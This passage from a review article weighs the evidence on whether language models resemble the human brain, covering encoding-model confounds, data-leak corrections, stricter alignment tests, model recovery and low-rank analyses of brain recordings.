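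The other control was the sound of the narration, which they reduced to nine numbers per word: the average energy in eight frequency bands and the loudness envelope. Embeddings of upcoming words predicted the sound of earlier words, again more accurately when the upcoming words were predictable. This control is closer to the real experiment because the regression maps embeddings to a different kind of signal, and because a listener's brain must represent the sound in some form. Both hallmarks also appeared in the audio of the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had played to their patients.

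A separate set of MEG recordings, from 27 people who heard computer-generated speech, adds to the case. The speech was designed to limit acoustic clues, such as the way one word's pronunciation runs into the next. The advantage for predictable words was missing from both the listeners' brain activity and the audio. If the effect originated in listeners' brains, it is not obvious why it would disappear when the acoustic one did. But each person contributed less than a tenth as much data, so the effect in the brain may have been too small to detect.

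### Why the usual corrections fail

As one correction, Goldstein and colleagues gave each word a random vector and dropped every repeat of a word pair, which should leave the regression with nothing to learn. When Schönmann and colleagues applied this correction to the Sherlock Holmes material, about 43,700 words remained, and random vectors still predicted the sound of earlier words. Language has many regularities besides exact word pairs. For example, "door" might follow "the", "a", "his" and "front" once each, and a regression could still learn that the word before "door" is usually short and unstressed.

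Residualising is more thorough. For each word, the researchers predict its embedding from the previous word's embedding and keep only the remainder:

x′ₜ = xₜ − x̂ₜ

where xₜ is the word's embedding and x̂ₜ is the linear prediction of it from xₜ₋₁. The remainder for "Liberty" contains nothing that a linear model could have worked out from "of". Within the embeddings this did what it should, and the remainders no longer predicted earlier embeddings. They did still predict earlier *sounds*, and still did so better for predictable words.

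This happens because the remainder for "Liberty" still identifies the word, and "Statue of" still comes just before it in the recording. The sound of a word isn't a linear function of its embedding, so removing the linear link between two embeddings leaves other links that the regression can learn. The same problem arises with brain activity, because removing regularities from the embeddings doesn't remove them from the signal researchers are trying to predict.

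Decoding, in which researchers predict the upcoming word from brain activity, has the same weakness, and so does Goldstein and colleagues' evidence from GPT-2's wrong guesses. GPT-2 computed each guess from the preceding words, so the guess is also related to those words, and a regression could exploit that relationship.

### What is left of pre-activation

Schönmann and colleagues conclude that this method can't show whether the brain predicts. One of their reviewers suggested that picking up on statistical dependencies might simply be prediction. They replied that a spectrogram of the speech also contains the dependencies but doesn't generate any predictions. They propose that brain activity before a word should count as evidence of prediction only if researchers can predict that activity better than they can predict a passive control system. This test is demanding because a brain recording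 is noisy and the audio is not. Their MEG data did not pass it, but they suggest that less noisy intracranial recordings might.

Other results point to the same confound. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) predicted intracranial recordings from a speech model that had received the 200 milliseconds of audio before each word. The predictions peaked before word onset, but removing that audio eliminated the peak. *No evidence of neural feature-specific pre-activation* describes a similar mistake in a study of tones. The most likely next tone was also physically similar to the previous one, so the response to the previous tone could look like a prediction of the next.

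Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, ran a different test on the same Sherlock Holmes recordings and the podcast data. They tested whether encoding models fitted to brain activity after a word begins also predict the activity before it, as pre-activation would suggest. A model fitted about 300 milliseconds after onset carried over, but only to a narrow window right before the word. They also adapted the test in which Caucheteux and colleagues had improved their fMRI predictions by adding upcoming words. In these recordings, which track brain activity at a finer timescale than fMRI, adding a word improved predictions only after the listener had heard it.

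A reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* objected that the brain might represent predicted words in a different format from words it has heard. Nastase and colleagues defend prediction in a similar way. Azizpour and colleagues replied to the reviewer that adding upcoming words should have helped if the brain represented them in any format linearly related to the embeddings. *eLife* still rated the evidence for their central conclusions as incomplete.

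The better evidence for pre-activation may come from experiments with carefully chosen sentences. Azizpour and colleagues mention studies in which brain activity just before a highly predictable noun revealed whether the noun was animate, but the one-second gap before the noun may have encouraged people to guess deliberately. *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models* describes a "semantic readiness potential", a signal that precedes a word only when the context strongly constrains what it can be. ESI (2026), a neuroscience institute in Frankfurt, reports on work suggesting that syntax limits when and how far the brain predicts. These findings suggest that people anticipate some words in some contexts, whereas a language model assigns probabilities at every position.

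### Does a shared objective explain the fit?

Even solid evidence of pre-activation wouldn't show that the brain learns by predicting words. That idea has some independent support. *What is the next structure?* describes an influential account in which a learner who expects one sentence structure but encounters another shifts later expectations towards the one encountered. But it also notes a debate over whether prediction errors help children learn words, since children can learn a word from a single encounter.

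The main evidence from language models is Schrimpf and colleagues' finding that models that are better at predicting the next word also tend to be better at predicting brain activity. Evelina Fedorenko, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *The Brain Guesses What Word Comes Ne-* that optimising for something like prediction "may be the shared objective" of brains and models.

In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) reproduced the correlation and then showed that little follows from it. They collected 97 representations from systems including GPT-2, BERT, fixed word embeddings, part-of-speech taggers, and translation models. For each representation, they fitted encoding models to predict fMRI recordings of five people listening to stories, and measured how well a simple linear readout predicted the next word. The accuracies of the two kinds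 of prediction correlated at 0.85.

They then measured how well each representation could reconstruct the other 96, after compressing each one to 20 numbers so that large representations wouldn't have an advantage from size alone. This measure of general usefulness correlated with brain scores at 0.86, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for word prediction. As a deliberately absurd comparison, they also measured how well each representation could reconstruct the inner states of an English-to-German translation model, and this correlated with brain scores at 0.78. Such a correlation doesn't reveal the brain's objective, because by the same reasoning we might conclude that English speakers understand stories by translating them into German, a language none of the five participants spoke fluently.

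Antonello and Huth suggest that a good representation of language is useful for many tasks. A representation that captures grammar, topic and word meaning helps to predict the next word, to translate a sentence, and to predict activity in a brain that has to keep track of the same things. Next-word prediction would then be one of several ways to discover useful features. They admit that their figure of 0.86 doesn't prove this account, just as the figure of 0.85 doesn't prove the rival one.

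They also compared layers within GPT-2. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, so if part of the brain represents next-word predictions in that form, the last layer should explain something there that other layers miss. They measured this as

unique contribution of last layer = R²(best layer and last layer together) − R²(best layer alone)

In the smallest GPT-2, the ninth of the twelve layers fitted the brain best, and the twelfth added nothing significant anywhere in the cortex.

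This is good evidence that the brain doesn't hold its predictions in the last layer's format. It is weaker evidence against the brain learning by prediction, because next-word training shaped all twelve layers, including the ninth, and a brain that learned by predicting might build general features too. Antonello and Huth also consider whether the brain predicts concepts rather than words. They find this plausible, but they want its supporters to say what result would refute it. They don't treat any of their findings as evidence against predictive coding.

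### Separating word prediction from brain fit

If word prediction explains the fit, changes that affect a model's predictions equally should also affect the fit equally. Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, tested this with three versions of GPT-2 and fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of Harry Potter. They gave each version extra next-word training on other parts of the chapter. They also scrambled the word order in each 20-word passage and ran the scrambled text through each version, both with and without the extra training. Scrambling keeps the individual words, so a loss of fit must come from worse word prediction or from losing information that spans several words, such as who threw the broom.

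They then compared how much scrambling hurt the two models' fit to the brain:

(tuned − tuned scrambled) − (original − original scrambled)

Merlin and Toneva chose a tuned version whose word prediction worsened about as much with scrambling as the original's did, so the effect of word prediction should cancel out. A difference remained in two language areas, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, which they suspect reflects information about combinations of words. A simpler comparison also suggests that word prediction doesn't fully explain the fit to the brain, since the tuned model predicted words better on scrambled text than the original did on normal text, yet fitted the brain worse.

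The remaining difference is uncertain. The eight participants varied a lot, which made statistical significance hard to reach. The subtraction also assumes that brain fit rises linearly with word prediction, but the two were only moderately correlated in the experiment (r = 0.61). Nor does the experiment test the effect of the training objective, because every model in it had learned by predicting the next word.

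*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) fine-tuned BERT to fit brain recordings badly. The model's fit dropped significantly for six participants, but its language modelling did not differ significantly from that of a comparison model tuned to keep its fit. A model can therefore lose much of its brain fit and still predict words. In stronger models, the link between brain fit and word prediction weakens anyway.

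A predictive objective does not produce the fit with the brain by itself; the models also have to learn from language. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025), models trained to fill in hidden pieces of protein sequences got brain scores of 0.03 or less, while every model trained on text with the same objective scored at least 0.23.

### Abstraction and intrinsic dimension

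If rich features explain the fit, it would help to measure a layer's richness without using brain data. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) use intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points really varies. A string coiled in a box takes up three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the string is enough to locate any point on it. Similarly, a layer may use thousands of numbers per token while its embeddings vary in far fewer directions.

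Researchers can estimate this from the distances between neighbouring points. In a d-dimensional set, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows roughly as rᵈ, so including twice as many neighbours requires a radius about 2^(1/d) times as large. The radius doubles on a string but grows by 41% on a sheet and only 7% in ten dimensions. Cheng and colleagues calculated d from such ratios, using each text model's embeddings of 10,000 random passages.

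Intrinsic dimension tended to peak in the middle layers, close to where the fit to the brain peaked. In the 32-layer model Pythia-6.9B, intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 13, while the fit was best at layer 14 for fMRI and layer 11 for intracranial recordings. Across six text models and three speech models, a layer's intrinsic dimension correlated with its fMRI fit at 0.72. In a statistical model that used both intrinsic dimension and surprisal to predict fMRI fit, surprisal contributed nothing. For intracranial recordings, surprisal contributed a little, but in the opposite direction to the one expected, since layers that were worse at predicting the next token fitted slightly better.

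Cheng and colleagues think that a language model first builds an abstract description of the text, which raises the intrinsic dimension of its representations, and then narrows that description down to choose the next token. Simple classifiers detected features such as swapped clauses best in layers near the peak in dimension. But high dimension alone isn't enough to predict brain activity well. Random features with a higher intrinsic dimension than the language models only reached a correlation of about 0.04 with fMRI activity, while the models' best layers exceeded 0.1. The researchers therefore treat intrinsic dimension as a symptom of rich features, not the cause of the fit.

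They also fine-tuned WavLM, a speech model, through its ninth layer to predict the fMRI responses of each of three listeners. The layer's fit to the brain improved, its intrinsic dimension rose, and a linear readout recovered the current word's meaning, as measured by its GloVe vector, more accurately. When they trained the same layer to match the text model Llama-3-8B, brain fit and the recovery of word meaning improved again, but intrinsic dimension did not rise. Better brain fit therefore seems to accompany better recovery of word meaning more reliably than it accompanies higher intrinsic dimension.

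WavLM had been trained on masked and noisy speech, so we can't infer from the intervention what brain training would do to a next-word predictor. Antonello also co-wrote both this study and the earlier feature account, so the study isn't fully independent support for that account. The comparison between layers again doesn't rule out that next-word training produced a layer's abstract features, even if that layer isn't the best at predicting the next word. Cheng and colleagues allow for this when they describe language modelling as a task, though perhaps not the only one, that is complex enough to require abstraction.

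### Shared features without a shared goal

Premise 2 is unproven, and the evidence leans against it as an explanation of the fit. It still has supporters. In September 2026, Xie and Alanwar listed next-word prediction among the computations that brains and language models share, though they also cited Antonello and Huth's warning.

The argument for shared representations doesn't require the brain and language models to share the goal of predicting the next word. If useful features explain the match, other training tasks that force a system to build those features should produce it too. BERT fits brain activity after learning to fill in blanks, and Whisper does after learning to transcribe speech. Merlin and Toneva cite a 2023 experiment in which training language models to summarise stories improved their fit to the brain without improving their next-word prediction. The similarity would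 then depend less on one training method, and it could extend to AI systems whose training goes well beyond predicting text.

However, the feature account is vaguer than the shared-objective account it replaces. A shared objective would give some reason to expect similar representations throughout the language system, while shared usefulness gives a reason to expect them only where the same features are useful to both the brain and the model. For example, both have to work out which noun a verb belongs to. But a listener also has to decide whether to trust the speaker and what to do next, and the features used for those decisions may have no counterpart in a model that learned to continue or transcribe text.

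## How much can a good fit to brain recordings prove?

Brains and language models may share a goal or only some useful features, but both explanations assume that the fit between them is real. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026), Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the three sets of brain recordings used in Schrimpf and colleagues' 2021 paper. They found that much of the fit came from how the earlier researchers had split the data, and that very simple features could produce most of the rest.

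### Neighbouring sentences on both sides of the split

Schrimpf and colleagues allowed sentences from the same passage to appear in both the fitting and the test data. A regression fitted to the first and third sentences of a passage could then do fairly well on the second by predicting a response between those two. Holdgraf and colleagues had warned about this leak in 2017. Part of the resemblance between neighbouring responses has nothing to do with the text and may come from changes in a reader's alertness, for example.

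To measure the leak, Hadidi and colleagues built features that record which sentences are close together in a passage but nothing about their words or meaning. Each sentence gets its own column, with the highest number for that sentence and smaller ones for its neighbours. For the second sentence of a four-sentence passage, the column might hold 0.6, 1, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four sentences, and zero for every sentence in other passages. If researchers hold out whole passages, these features can't help predict the brain responses to them, because the columns for a held-out passage contain only zeros in the data used to fit the regression.

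With shuffled data, the timing features matched or beat GPT2-xl on all three sets of recordings. The researchers also measured how much of GPT2-xl's success the timing features could account for:

share accounted for = 1 − [R²(simple features and model) − R²(simple features)] / R²(model)

If GPT2-xl alone explains 3% of the variance, the simple features 2.5%, and both together 3.3%, then GPT2-xl adds 0.8 percentage points to the simple features. That is about 27% of what it explains alone, so the simple features account for the other 73%. In the real data, the timing features accounted for over 80% of GPT2-xl's explained variance in the passage-reading fMRI, over 50% in the intracranial recordings, and nearly 100% in the story-listening fMRI. Some of that variance may still reflect language, since sentences in the same passage usually share a topic, but the shuffled analysis can't separate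 language from timing.

Besides inflating scores, shuffling changed which of GPT2-xl's layers best fitted the passage-reading data. The early and late layers fitted best when the researchers shuffled the data, and the middle layers fitted best when they held out whole passages. The two rankings of layers were strongly opposed, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.86.

Without shuffling, next-word transformers also no longer consistently beat BERT-like models or recurrent networks. Schrimpf and colleagues' main evidence for a shared objective was the correlation between models' word prediction and brain scores. Among the 34 models that represent words in context, this correlation was no longer significant in any of the three datasets. It was significant only when the analysis included two models with fixed word embeddings, which score poorly on both measures.

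### Which token stands for the sentence?

The passage-reading experiment provides one brain response per sentence, so researchers have to reduce each sentence's token embeddings to a single list of numbers. Schrimpf and colleagues used the embedding of the last token, which was always a full stop.

Using the last token's embedding to represent a sentence probably suits next-word models. In GPT-2, only the last token can draw on the whole sentence, so its embedding is a natural place to look for a summary. Every token in BERT can do this, so there is less reason to expect the summary in the last one. Hadidi and colleagues compared each next-word transformer with each BERT-like one, this time holding out whole passages. When they used the last token, 51% of the comparisons significantly favoured the next-word model, but fewer than 10% did when they averaged or summed the embeddings of all the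 tokens.

Researchers who use only one of these methods can therefore mistake a property of the method for a property of the brain. The problem is smaller for intracranial recordings, which are fast enough to measure the brain's response to each word separately.

### What an untrained model knows

Schrimpf and colleagues also took the fairly high scores of an untrained GPT2-xl as a sign that the transformer architecture itself might be somewhat brainlike. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found a simpler explanation for those scores in the passage-reading data.

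The embeddings of an untrained GPT-2 still carry some information about the text. The model adds a different random vector at each position, so sentences that come at the same point in their passages, such as fourth, get somewhat similar embeddings. One of the model's standard operations also turns random numbers that average zero into numbers with a positive average. When researchers sum the embeddings of all the tokens in a sentence, this positive part of the total increases with the sentence's length.

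Sentence length and position accounted for 98% of the variance that the untrained model explained in one passage-reading experiment, and for all of it in the other. Hadidi and colleagues later extended the result to all three sets of recordings. They used position and word rate (the number of words in each sentence or scan), except in the intracranial data, where each recording covers a single word and position was enough. Once the regression included these features, adding the untrained model did not significantly improve predictions for any voxel, electrode or brain region. In these recordings, at least, the untrained model's score is not evidence for a brainlike architecture.

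For the trained model, Feghhi and colleagues added features in order of complexity. They started with length and position, then added a fixed embedding for each word, and then embeddings that distinguish word senses, such as the two meanings of "mouse". To represent sentence structure, they averaged GPT2-xl's embeddings over 100 sentences with the same grammar but different content words. For each feature, the table shows the variance explained by the best combination that included it and nothing more complex.

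| Most complex feature included | Experiment with 384 sentences | Experiment with 243 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence length and position | 1.34% | 3.14% |
| Fixed word embeddings | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| Word-sense embeddings | 2.60% | 3.98% |
| Sentence structure | 2.68% | 4.25% |
| GPT2-xl added to the others | 3.19% | 4.49% |
| GPT2-xl alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |

In the smaller experiment, length, position and fixed word embeddings together did better than GPT2-xl. In the larger one, they scored a little under 80% as high as GPT2-xl. In the story-listening data, GPT2-xl did not predict any of the 60 brain regions significantly better than a constant, after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

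Hadidi and colleagues found with their later methods that simple features accounted for over 80% of GPT2-xl's explained variance in every dataset. Adding GPT2-xl to those features significantly improved predictions in about 3% of voxels, 5% of electrodes and none of the regions in the story data. The results for three other language models were similar.

The overlap shows that the simple features and GPT2-xl predict the same variance, but not which of them the brain represents. It therefore doesn't establish that the brain areas respond only to sentence length and position. In the intracranial experiment, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence, and a feature that counts words will predict that rise too. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and conclude that the passage-reading data are unsuitable for working out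 which linguistic features account for the fit.

### How far the correction reaches

Samuel Nastase, who worked on the 2022 podcast study, reviewed the preprint of the Hadidi paper in June 2025. In *Open reviews*, he called it "unequivocally correct in pointing out certain methodological missteps", but he worried that readers would take it as an indictment of the whole field. He checked papers from several groups, including his own, and found that they had kept stretches of time together, though he admitted picking papers he knew.

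A broader count supports him. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had shuffled its data. In all, they found eight studies with shuffled splits. Most of these used the same recordings as Schrimpf and colleagues, and only one of the eight clearly reported the shuffling. Several findings that the 2021 paper inspired may need rechecking, including a claim that models fit the brain better after training to follow instructions.

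Nastase also objected that the three sets of recordings are unusual. Two use isolated sentences or short passages instead of long stories, and all three have few participants. The link between word prediction and brain scores does appear in Caucheteux and King's much larger sample, and in Antonello and Huth's data, which cover five hours of stories per person. Hadidi and colleagues agree that results elsewhere are mixed but lean positive.

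He was also concerned about the choice of voxels. Schrimpf and colleagues had kept those that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words, which favours voxels with a uniformly high response to sentences. But an encoding model needs responses that vary from one sentence to the next. If responses vary less in these voxels than in others, the choice could give simple features an unfair advantage. Hadidi and colleagues cite evidence that responses in these voxels do vary reliably, but they list the possible unfair advantage among their study's limitations.

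The small datasets also put language models at a disadvantage. GPT2-xl represents each token with 1,600 numbers, but the smaller passage-reading experiment has only 243 sentences. Ridge regression reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it, and the problem is worse for a model with many features than for one with five. The gap between language models and simple features may be much wider in experiments with tens of thousands of measurements per person, such as those of Antonello and colleagues.

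The preprint's title referred to "illusions of alignment" that "emerge from fragile methods", whereas the published title says only that spurious alignment "can emerge". In September 2026, five months after the published correction, Xie and Alanwar still reported the 2021 result that the strongest transformers explain close to 100% of the explainable variance.

### A stricter test that no model passed

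Avoiding these errors still leaves the question of what a good score should count for. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, reserves the word "alignment" for models that pass four tests:

1. The model's embeddings must predict new brain activity better than nuisance variables and better than the best of several control features. The controls include random numbers that change as slowly as the real features, and the model's own features shifted in time.
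2. The model must predict some brain locations better than others, in the same pattern as a recording from a real brain location would.
3. Removing one kind of information from the embeddings, such as surprisal, must harm the predictions of matching brain responses more than the predictions of others.
4. The score must come close enough to the agreement between brain recordings themselves.

A model must pass every test to pass overall. Jia applied the tests to six models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and three sets of recordings: intracranial data from people watching films, the podcast data, and the MEG-MASC collection of MEG recordings. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the four tests.

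The study that produced the result of zero out of 146 has serious weaknesses of its own. Jia reanalysed processed recordings and stored embeddings, and the basic effect was mostly missing even before any comparison with controls, with only 35 of 414 prediction scores above zero. Goldstein and colleagues had found clearly positive scores in the podcast recordings, so Jia's procedure may have been too insensitive to detect a fit that was there.

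The first test is also hard to pass when scores are noisy, because the model has to beat the *best* control. If eight equally useless controls have independent, normally distributed errors, their highest score will on average be about 1.4 standard deviations above their true score, so a model with a small but real advantage will often lose. Some controls, such as the model's embeddings of scrambled text, also contain real linguistic information, and Jia accepts that they can absorb part of a true effect.

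The 146 failed comparisons are also not all independent, since 134 of them came from only 11 people in MEG-MASC. Only one of MEG-MASC's recording runs was usable for the test of patterns across locations. Jia recorded all 4,320 results of the third test as failures because no model had passed the first, so the third test added little.

To check whether the tests could be passed at all, Jia treated one brain recording as a model of another. The brain data passed the pattern test on all nine summary measures for the film recordings, but failed on all nine for the podcast recordings. If one listener's brain can't pass as a model of another's, we can learn very little from a language model's failure on the same data. Jia reports no such check for MEG-MASC, the source of most of the comparisons. Artificial data with a planted signal passed all four tests, but that signal gave a prediction score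 of 0.99, far stronger than anything in real recordings.

Jia doesn't claim that language models and brains are unrelated, and says that larger models might pass. The study is more persuasive about standards of evidence. More than half of the 2,304 pattern comparisons were positive before Jia added the controls, so a less careful analysis could have reported hundreds of apparent successes.

### From a good fit to a similar brain

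Suppose the measurements are sound and a language model does predict brain activity well. People sometimes conclude that the model works like the brain, reasoning that if a model works like the brain, its internal states will predict brain activity.

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin criticised this pattern of reasoning in *On logical inference over brains, behaviour, and artificial neural networks* (2023). The argument is a case of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring a cause from an effect that could have had other causes. For example, a stopped clock does not prove that its battery is dead, because a jammed gear could also have stopped it.

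As a point of logic this is correct. But scientists rarely have proofs, and a stopped clock is still a reason to suspect the battery. Evidence can make a claim more probable without proving it, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

H is the claim, here that the model processes language as the brain does, and E is the evidence, a good fit to brain recordings. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Before seeing the recordings, someone gives the claim a probability of 20%. They think a good fit would have a 90% chance of appearing if the claim were true, and a 70% chance if it were false, because many systems with useful language features would fit well too. Then

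0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 0.24

so the good fit raises the probability from 20% to about 24%. If a system unlike the brain had only a 10% chance of fitting well, the same evidence would raise it to 69%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how easily *other* systems could achieve the same fit, and a brain score contains no information about that.

Ten encoding studies provide less evidence than ten independent results would. If rich language features are enough to predict brain activity, they will probably be enough in all ten studies, whether or not the model works like a brain. Ten independent results of this strength would together raise the probability from 20% to about 76%, so ten encoding studies would raise it by less.

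Not every large network fits brain recordings well, since models trained on protein sequences did very poorly, as the previous section described. But among systems that carry information about language, quite different ones can reach similar scores. Singh, Antonello and colleagues used an AI system to answer a series of plain-language questions about each moment of a story, and used the answers as the features of an encoding model. According to Nastase in *Open reviews*, a version with just 35 questions predicted fMRI activity about as well as a language model's much longer embeddings. The 35 answers contain useful information about the story, but they don't model how the brain works that information out.

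Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several incompatible theories. It affects behavioural evidence too. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) compared language models with people who guessed missing words. GPT-2 and another next-word model, Pythia, matched the human guesses better than RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. But the paper found that the models arrived at their probabilities in very different ways, even when they correlated with the human data to a similar degree. The closer match therefore doesn't establish that people also understand sentences by predicting the next word.

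Underdetermination also weakens the more careful claim by Nastase and colleagues that brains and language models share a representational format, a code distributed over many units. They offer this as an alternative to theories in which the brain applies rules to symbols. But a brain that applied such rules would have to do so with large groups of neurons, so researchers could still find information about grammar and meaning spread over many recording sites. An encoding model could predict that activity from a language model's embeddings if the embeddings carried the same information. To decide between the theories, researchers would need a case where the theories predict different brain activity.

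Comparing a model's mechanism with the brain's requires knowing the brain's mechanism, so the comparison may be harder for language than for vision. Neuroscientists have a fairly detailed account of the stages of visual processing, but *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that the stages of language processing in the brain are much less well understood.

### Would researchers recognise the right model?

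Researchers can use a test called model recovery to find out how well a fit identifies the model behind the data. They generate artificial responses from one model, fit all the candidate models to those responses, and check whether the model that generated them fits best.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this with 20 vision networks. They began with 4.5 million human judgments from a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. A model can perform the task by comparing its representations of the pictures. If S(b, c) is the similarity of pictures b and c, the model picks a as the odd one out with probability

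P(a) = 1 / (1 + e^([S(a, b) − S(b, c)]/T) + e^([S(a, c) − S(b, c)]/T))

where T controls how random the choices are. For example, suppose a dog and a wolf have a similarity of 2, each has a similarity of 0 to a chair, and T is 1. The model then picks the chair 79% of the time.

The researchers fitted a linear transformation to each network, stretching and mixing its features to bring its choices as close as possible to the human ones. They set T to make the choices about as inconsistent as people's. They then used each network in turn to generate artificial judgments, and for each of the 20 networks, including the source, they fitted a new transformation from scratch to predict those judgments.

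With a few thousand judgments, the true source ranked first less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, a typical number for a small-scale experiment, it ranked first less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80% of the time. Guessing would give 5%, so the fit does carry information about the source. But the errors were systematic. A version of CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model, repeatedly ranked first on data that other networks had produced.

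Flexible fitting caused much of the difficulty in identifying the source network. Networks whose features needed a lot of reshaping to match human judgments were especially hard to identify, because the reshaping had removed much of what distinguished them. When the researchers allowed less reshaping, they could identify the source more reliably, but the networks predicted human judgments less well. An encoding model relies on the same kind of flexibility when it gives each of a language model's features a weight.

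Avitan and Golan caution that the numbers can't be applied to brain recordings, which contain many continuous measurements instead of single choices. The simulation was also easier than a real experiment because the true source was always among the candidates. In a real experiment, the true source is a human brain, which is not among the candidates.

Another approach is to compare a model's scores across many brain areas instead of looking for a high score in one. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, used fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than a thousand three-second video clips. They measured how closely the activity in one visual area of one person matched every visual area of another person, which gave each area a profile of scores. As an invented example, V1, the first visual area of the cortex, might match another person's V1 at 0.8,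 the neighbouring area V2 at 0.6, and an area that responds to faces at 0.2. A network layer that scored 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75 on the same three areas would look as good as a human V1 if we only checked V1, but its profile would be wrong, mainly because it matches the face area much too closely.

The profiles were very similar from person to person but differed between brain areas. For several areas, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections in the brain, which the researchers took from scans of 1,065 other people. None of the 47 vision models reproduced the profiles as well as another human brain did. But many quite different models practically tied for first place on ordinary scores, and with linear regression the best of them predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain could. The V-JEPA 2 family of video models had the highest ordinary scores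 but some of the poorer profiles.

Jia's second test rests on the same idea, but the evidence here is much stronger because human brains passed. However, this evidence is about vision. Visual areas differ greatly in what they respond to, from simple edges to whole faces, whereas recent studies find responses to both grammar and word meaning throughout the language network. If language areas have less distinctive profiles, the same test will be worse at distinguishing between language models.

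Avitan and Golan suggest another way to make a good fit more informative: choose stimuli on which the candidate models disagree. Most encoding studies use ordinary stories, for which all models with good language features will make similar predictions. If two models predict different brain responses to the same sentence, at least one must be wrong.

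## Which parts of a language model match the brain, and which do not?

An embedding carries many kinds of information at once, including a word's meaning, its position in the sentence and what is likely to follow. A brain score alone doesn't show which of these predicted the brain activity. Even if some of the fit between language models and brains survives every correction in the previous section, its implications for humanlike AI depend on what the two have in common, because a model could share a person's grasp of grammar and little else.

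### A few directions do most of the predicting

Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, tried to isolate the part of an embedding that predicts brain activity. They used intracranial recordings from Goldstein and colleagues' podcast experiment and from three people watching the film *Cars 2*, and fMRI recordings of eight people listening to stories. The embeddings came from five trained models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, and from a GPT-2 with random weights.

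The part they were looking for is a set of directions. An embedding with 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a weighted sum of the numbers, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Reduced-rank regression finds the few directions that matter most for predicting the recordings. It works like this:

1. Fit a ridge regression from the embeddings X to all the recording sites at once. This gives a table of weights W, with a column for each site.
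2. Compute the predicted responses, Ŷ = XW. Many sites respond alike, so a few patterns across sites account for most of the variation in these predictions. A standard procedure called singular value decomposition finds the k most important patterns, Vₖ.
3. Convert the patterns into directions in the embedding, Aₖ = WVₖ.
4. Reduce every embedding to its k coordinates along those directions, fit a new regression on these alone, and test it on held-out recordings.
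5. Repeat with a larger k until the predictions stop improving.

If every electrode's predicted response were a stronger or weaker copy of the same signal, the third step would give a single direction, no matter how many numbers the embedding had.

Between 1% and 3% of the dimensions were enough to match the performance of the full embeddings. For GPT2-xl, that would be 16 to 48 of its 1,600 dimensions. The reduced embeddings often predicted brain activity better than the full ones, presumably because the regression had fewer irrelevant numbers to overfit.

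The directions also carried over from person to person. Paris and Finn found them using all the participants but one, then fitted only the final regression to the person they had left out. For the podcast and the fMRI stories, this required about as few directions as when that person's data had helped to choose them. It worked less well for *Cars 2*, where only two participants remained after one was left out. Directions from one dataset also helped with another, but less. The loss tended to be larger when the embeddings of the two texts varied in different ways (r = 0.58).

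For comparison, Paris and Finn used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most, without using brain data. It generally needed hundreds of directions to predict brain activity equally well. The largest differences between words in the model are therefore not the ones that best predict brain activity, which Paris and Finn take as a sign that the model and the brain organise language differently. However, the result may partly reflect a quirk of transformers. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, mention research showing that a few dimensions of a transformer's embeddings tend to dominate the others unless researchers rescale them. If those dimensions carry little information about language, the directions of greatest variation are a poor guide to what the model represents.

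The part of an embedding that predicts these recordings is small, and much of it is the same for different listeners. The other 97% may still match brain activity that the recordings don't capture. Each fMRI voxel pools the activity of a huge number of neurons, and Paris and Finn acknowledge that their recordings may contain so little signal that tens of directions are enough to predict it. The GPT-2 with random weights supports this explanation, because it also needed few directions even though it had learned nothing. They also suggest that the embeddings may lack some of the information in the recordings, in which case better models would reveal a larger overlap.

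Paris and Finn also asked what information the predictive directions carry. In all three datasets, a word's position in its sentence and GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word were easier to recover from these directions than from the same number of principal components. The same was true of a word's concreteness only in the fMRI data. Across all the features they examined, the pattern was similar for the two intracranial datasets (r = 0.70), but neither resembled the fMRI pattern (r = −0.11 and −0.12). Which part of a model matches the brain therefore depends partly on the recording method.

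One of the recoverable features was the loudness of the speech, but the models had received only a transcript, so the directions must encode some property of the text that correlates with loudness. Sentence position might also be a proxy for something else, and Hadidi and colleagues had already shown how much of a brain score can be explained by position.

### Brain fit follows grammar more than knowledge

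Researchers can also find out what brains and models share by tracking how the fit between them changes as a model learns. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this with eight Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested each model at 34 checkpoints, from before training to about 300 billion tokens, against five sets of recordings from the language network. They kept whole topics or stories out of the fitting data, which avoids the leak in the 2021 study.

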